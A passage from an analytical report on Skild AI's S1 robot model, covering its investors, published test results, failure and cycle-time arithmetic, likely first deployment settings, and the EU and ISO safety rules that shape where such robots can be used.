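| Agility Robotics | Schaeffler, DCVC, Playground Global | Moving containers in warehouses and factories |

Field AI's first markets overlap heavily with Skild's inspection, security and construction work. Two of Physical Intelligence's early users were Ultra, whose robot arms pack online orders, and Weave Robotics, whose machines fold laundry. Packing is ordinary warehouse work, but laundry differs from Skild's uses. None of the investors in the table runs laundries, so the investor list doesn't explain that difference.

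The companies share some backers, which complicates the comparison. Bezos invested in both Field AI and Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA in Field AI, and Samsung and Salesforce in Physical Intelligence. Shared investors could have pushed all of these companies toward the same customers. A simpler explanation is that every robot company can see that warehouses and industrial sites have repetitive work, trouble finding staff, and managers who are used to buying machines.

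If robot companies start in factories about as often without a factory owner as an investor as with one, such an investment should hardly change a forecast of factory use. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so a forecast of 80% would stay near 80%.

When Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, invested in Agility in 2024, it also agreed to buy Agility's humanoids for its own plants. The purchase agreement was a much better indication of where the robots would go than the investment was. None of Skild's January backers has announced anything similar.

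Even orders can far exceed the number of robots at work. Agility went public in November 2026, so it has to publish figures that Skild can keep private. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found nine committed facilities in Agility's filing but only three robots at its flagship customer, and revenue of $174,362 for the first half of the year. Agility also had a $300 million order for 1,000 robots from a related party (a buyer with close ties to the company), but it won't start shipping them until 2027.

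## What performance tests imply about the first uses

A customer that tries out a robot will keep it only if it finishes its work reliably and on time. Skild has published test results for S1, its newest model, but very little about how often its robots fail at customers' sites. Some workplaces can tolerate far more failures than others, so even laboratory results help show which ones could use the software soon.

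### How S1 learns from a video

Many robot foundation models, known as vision-language-action models, turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Words are enough for "hand me the mug", but they are a poor way to explain how to fold a fitted sheet. S1 takes a video of someone doing the job instead.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, published in August 2026, describes how the company trained the model on recorded tasks. Each task was identified only by a demonstration, which might come from a different room, camera angle or body. Copying the demonstrator's movements would have failed, so to predict the right actions the model had to learn what the demonstrator was trying to do, which objects matched those in front of the robot, and how much of the job was done.

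This in-context learning lets an operator teach a new job by filming it once and adding the video to the model's input. Skild demonstrated this with four tasks that were not in the training data: potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The tasks took up to ten minutes and involved dozens of steps.

Skild published a timeline for the plant task. The soil, pot and plant arrived at its office at 8:54 p.m., and staff spent 22 minutes setting up. They recorded from 9:16 to 9:22, and the robot began work at 9:27. Skild's headline figure of 11 minutes starts at 9:16, so it excludes the setup.

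S1 can also depart from the video when necessary. It watered a plant from a cup when there was no watering can, and topped off a glass that was already nearly full. Pathak told Wessling that when S1 flipped a pancake, the team searched its training data for examples of flipping and found none. The results are impressive, but Skild chose which videos to publish. The company warned in September that a clip of a robot that succeeds 10% of the time can look just like one of a robot that succeeds 99% of the time.

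### What Skild measured

Skild also ran a controlled comparison between models trained to follow video demonstrations and models trained to follow written instructions. Both types used the same data and computing power and had almost the same design. Skild repeated the comparison with 1,000 to 100,000 hours of data. Both types were Skild's own, so the results don't show how S1 would do against a competitor's product.

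| Test | Given one video | Given written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks, 1,000 hours of training data | 43% | 53% |
| Seen tasks, S1 | 96% | lower |
| Unseen tasks, 100,000 hours of training data | 66% | 9% |
| Unseen tasks, after 2,000 further examples | 66%, without using the examples | 86% |

The 96% comes from Popa, and the other percentages from Skild's post. Skild did not list the tasks in its two test sets or say how many trials it ran. A score of 66% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points with 50 trials and about 3 with 1,000. Either margin hardly matters next to the gap between 66% and 9%, but a customer would want to know whether the true figure was nearer 55% or 75%.

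The scores are averages for each step of a task, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. This is a sensible way to compare two models, but Mossalgue points out in *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video* that it doesn't show how often S1 finishes a whole job without help.

Skild then trained the language model further, using between 1 and 2,000 teleoperated examples of the unseen tasks. It estimated that the model needed about 380 examples to match S1's performance from one video. NVIDIA wrote that a person might take 50 to 100 hours to collect that many. At the same pace, the 2,000 examples that raised the score to 86% would take roughly 260 to 530 hours. A factory might pay for that if a robot will do the same job for a year, but the expense would be hard to justify for folding one household's laundry.

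Skild also changed the scene to see when the models would fail. It moved objects by up to 30 centimeters, replaced them with similar ones, and finally arranged them so that half the actions needed the robot's other arm. In the hardest of these tests, the language model's score fell up to three times as much as the video model's. The video model performed well when objects had moved since the demonstration, but much worse when the robot had to switch arms. If someone noticed the problem, an operator could fix it by filming a new demonstration.

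Generalist AI, another developer of robot models, has reported similar results for simpler work. According to Mossalgue, its GEN-1.5 model averaged 59% on ten short tasks after seeing 3 to 12 seconds of one demonstration, and 83% after a little training on five minutes of data. At both companies, one example gave the robot a useful start, and more data improved its performance considerably.

### Accuracy in Houston

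The best result from a customer's site comes from the Houston server line. Gupta told Crow that Skild's earlier model needed three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy, and that with S1 the team got there with three hours of data. By September 2026, accuracy was 98.9%. He didn't define accuracy, give the number of trials or say how much more data the team used to reach 98.9%.

Even in Houston, Skild used hours of data rather than a single video. The saving is still useful on a line whose product changes about once a year, because engineers can collect three hours of data in an afternoon.

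Gupta didn't expect S1 to be ready for customers to install until 2027, and Skild announced its $100 million run-rate revenue only about two weeks after releasing the model, so that revenue must have come mainly from earlier models. Skild wrote in August that S1 was "already at work" with commercial partners, which could include pilots such as Mitsui's kitchens, but no report of a wider rollout had appeared by early December. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), published in late September, covered robots playing soccer and included no new accuracy figures for customers' jobs.

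### How many failures a customer would see

The table is based on a hypothetical production line that makes 1,000 assemblies a day, where a worker needs five minutes to fix each failure. It shows why it matters whether a success rate refers to a complete job or a single step.

| Success rate | Failed assemblies a day | Staff time to fix them |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% of complete jobs | 11 | 55 minutes |
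| 99% of steps, with 18 steps in a job | about 165 | about 14 hours |
| 98.9% of steps, with 18 steps in a job | about 180 | about 15 hours |
| 66% of complete jobs | 340 | about 28 hours |

The second row comes from multiplying 0.99 by itself 18 times, which gives about 0.83, so about 83% of attempts finish without an error. This assumes a failure at one step doesn't affect the others. Eighteen steps is realistic for a job like the one in Houston, which includes 16 screws.

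If Gupta's 98.9% is the success rate for complete assemblies, each of the 18 steps must succeed about 99.94% of the time, which would be very good. If it is the success rate for individual steps, nearly one assembly in five would have an error. The first reading seems more natural because he was talking about a factory job, but he could have meant either.

The last row makes S1 look better than it is, because its 66% on unseen tasks measures steps rather than whole tasks. At 66% a step, a robot would complete 18 independent steps about once in 1,800 attempts. S1 probably does better on some jobs, since it often tries again after a mistake and its success rate varies between tasks. But a customer couldn't film an unfamiliar 18-step job and leave the robot to do it unsupervised the same day.

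Retrying can help a great deal. If a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps notices every failure and gets one more try, with the same chance of success, it completes 99.99% of steps and would finish about 99.8% of 18-step jobs properly. Retrying only helps when the first failure does no damage, so it would help with a screw that misses its hole but not with one that cracks a circuit board.

If the hypothetical line reached the 99.99% success rate that Samsung's Hauser wants, it would have one failure every ten days instead of 11 a day. Skild AI wrote in September that the last 5% of performance takes much more effort than the first 95%, so closing the remaining gap may take longer than Skild's progress in Houston suggests.

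### An accurate robot can still be too slow

Skild AI gives the example of a line with ten stations, five run by robots and five by people. Each station has to finish within about the same cycle time, because the slowest sets the pace. In Skild's view, 99.9% accuracy doesn't make a robot "almost deployable" if it takes ten times too long.

A ten-station line with a cycle time of 60 seconds, for example, makes 60 units an hour. If a robot at one station takes 90 seconds, output falls to 40 units an hour, and the other nine stations are idle a third of the time. Two robots working side by side would solve the problem, but the customer would have to buy both and find the floor space.

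The Houston job takes several minutes. If it took four, a pair of arms working around the clock could do 360 assemblies a day, so a line making 1,000 a day would need three pairs. Skild has not published the actual time, how many pairs of arms it uses or how S1's speed compares with a person's.

Failures also slow the line. If the station stands idle for five minutes after each one, a 1.1% failure rate adds an average of about three seconds to every assembly. A 34% failure rate adds 102 seconds, which would nearly triple a 60-second cycle time. A stock of finished parts after the robot's station can keep the rest of the line moving during a short stop, but no reasonable stock could make up for a 34% failure rate.

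Robots that bring parts to a line can work more slowly than robots on the line. Popa reported that a British startup's wheeled humanoid worked an eight-hour shift at a Siemens factory in Germany in January, moving about 60 totes (plastic carrying boxes) an hour. One tote a minute would be too slow for many sorting lines but fast enough to supply a workbench that uses one every ten minutes.

### What outside tests have found

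No outside group had published a test of S1 by early December 2026. The best independent evidence concerns models from Skild's competitor Physical Intelligence, which has released several for anyone to download.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of Physical Intelligence's π0 model on their own robot, without training it on their tasks. The model succeeded roughly 20% to 50% of the time on simple jobs. The same year, Atreya and colleagues organized RoboArena, in which seven universities compared seven robot models in more than 600 paired trials. The judges didn't know which model was controlling the robot, so this was a fair way to rank the models, but the top-ranked model may still be too unreliable for a customer.

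Longer jobs were even harder. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by Stanford researchers, set 50 household tasks in simulation. The winning team built on π0.5, a later Physical Intelligence model, and scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks.

In December 2026, Multiverse Computing reported a score of 20.5% for π0.5 on MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark of simulated indoor tasks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Multiverse's own smaller version of the model scored 30.8%. Multiverse had an interest in making the original look weak, so its test is less neutral than the university tests, but both scores are low.

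S1 may well be better than these models, most of which are older. The tests also used varied everyday objects and often gave the model no practice on the task, while the Houston robots do one job that Skild prepared them for. The same technology can reach 98.9% at a prepared station and fail most of the time in an unfamiliar kitchen. These results suggest that the robots are better suited to places where a customer can choose one job, collect some data and repeat the job thousands of times.

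### Where today's error rates are acceptable

How accurate a robot has to be depends on what a failure costs. Ignoring the price of the robot, it breaks even when:

*cost of one failure = saving from one success × success rate ÷ failure rate*

If each finished job saves $2 of labor, a robot with a 66% success rate breaks even when a failure costs about $3.90. The break-even cost rises to $38 at 95% and about $180 at 98.9%. A 95% success rate could be acceptable in a warehouse if most failures meant picking up a dropped box. A server tray can be worth tens of thousands of dollars, so even 98.9% would be too low in Houston if most failures ruined the tray. Presumably most failures there are minor, such as a screw that needs another turn.

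Errors are easier to tolerate when the robot repeats the same task, someone nearby can help, and failures have minor consequences. The ranking below is a judgment based on those conditions and doesn't consider how much each kind of customer would pay.

| Rank | Setting | Repetition | Help nearby | Cost of a typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warehouses | Same movements, varied items | Staff on the same floor | Usually low |
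| 2 | Factories | Same job all day | Operators and technicians | Low beside the line, high on it |
| 3 | Data centers | Same inspection rounds | Few people | Low for a missed reading, very high for a damaged cable |
| 4 | Hospitals | Deliveries repeat, but most care doesn't | Many people, but busy | Low for linen, severe for patients |
| 5 | Homes | Little | Usually nobody trained | Anything from a broken cup to an injured child |

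Warehouses rank slightly ahead of factories as a first use because a worker can usually redo a failed pick without stopping anyone else. Factory tasks vary less, though, and a robot that feeds parts to a production line can fail with almost as little disruption as one in a warehouse. A good customer or an easy first job could reverse the order.

Companies are moving carefully even in these favorable settings. The logistics company GXO and the humanoid maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 robots in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Foxconn planned to start its own humanoid trial in Houston with fewer than ten machines, which would move parts and fasten screws, jobs that vary little (Tuddenham and Sahota, *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer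 Says*, 2026). A Foxconn engineer said there was no timeline for harder tasks.

Data centers rank third only because the jobs there differ so much. An inspection robot that misreads a gauge can read it again without holding up a production line. But the building is almost empty, so a stuck robot may wait hours for help. Gupta told The Next Web that data centers belong in the first group with factories and warehouses, which is reasonable for inspection but optimistic for repairs.

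Hospitals have plenty of staff, but nurses have little time to help a robot that gets stuck, so a closed storeroom would rank much higher than a ward as a place to use robots first. The plan Skild AI described in March also puts hospitals after factories and before homes.

Homes are the least suitable place to start by nearly every measure. Speed would matter less in a home than in a factory, but every home is different, and a home robot has to do many jobs a few times each, the kind of work on which S1's results are weakest. Pathak told Wessling that the technology was "not quite" ready for homes.

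### Safety rules and the order of use

Safety rules mostly favor the same order, because a company can more easily show that a robot is safe where it controls who comes near. *ISO/WD 25874*, a draft listed by Albania's standards body, DPS, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Most factories, warehouses and data centers fit that definition, while hospital wards and homes don't.

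The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the fences or sensors that protect people, according to The Robot Report. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the revision added cybersecurity requirements and two classes of robot, and incorporated the rules for robots that share a space with people.

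The controls maker IDEC says that, under the revised standard, a robot application includes the objects the robot handles and the program for its task. An arm that safely stacks cardboard boxes may be dangerous when it carries knives. S1 might start a new job minutes after someone films it, but the plant would still have to check that job for hazards.

A plant can reduce the work of reassessment by deciding in advance what the robot may do. It might fence off an area, limit the arm's speed and force, and allow only certain tools and parts. A conventional safety controller, separate from Skild's model, would stop the arm if someone opened the gate. Operators could then film new jobs within those limits without a full reassessment each time. Setting and enforcing such limits is fairly simple in a factory cell but close to impossible in a family kitchen.

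From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will explicitly require such limits. If a machine's behavior can change as it learns, its control system must keep it within "its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time. The maker's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable changes in behavior.

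Some machines will also need an assessment by an outside body. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, lists six categories of these machines and components, including safety components that use machine learning. Machine learning triggers the requirement only where it provides a safety function, such as a camera system that stops an arm when a person approaches. Popa described the category more broadly than the regulation does, writing that it covers machinery with self-evolving behavior in general and that a model like S1 is close to the center of the definition.

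S1 probably won't trigger compulsory outside assessment if it only controls how the arm drives a screw and a conventional scanner stops the arm. A robot in a home or on a hospital ward can't be fenced off, so its maker may want a learned model to recognize people and avoid them. Outside assessment would then be compulsory if the regulation covers the machine.

Household robots might be partly exempt from the regulation, which excludes many domestic appliances that other EU laws cover. It is unclear whether a general-purpose robot with arms counts as a household appliance. Its maker would still have to meet other product-safety rules, so the exclusion is unlikely to bring robots into homes sooner.

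A customer can also become responsible for a robot by changing it. The law treats a change as a "substantial modification" if, for example, the maker didn't plan for it and it creates a new hazard that requires new guards. Whoever made the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties. This could happen to a bakery that filmed a new job involving a hot oven. Skild and its hardware partners could prevent this by listing the permitted kinds of job, though a long list would require a long risk assessment.

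In July 2026, the EU decided to regulate high-risk AI in machines mainly through the Machinery Regulation instead of its AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must write the detailed requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Skild hasn't said whether it sells in Europe, but its partners ABB and Universal Robots do. They will need to know the requirements before they build Skild's software into their products.

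Humanoids face an additional delay, because a robot that balances on two legs may fall over when someone cuts its power. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the existing standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites, according to MTA, a British trade association. ISO is working on a standard for self-balancing industrial robots, which was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, says the project began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should arrive around mid-2028. Until then, companies will find it easier to get approval for fixed arms and stable wheeled robots, most of which suit factories and warehouses better than homes with stairs.
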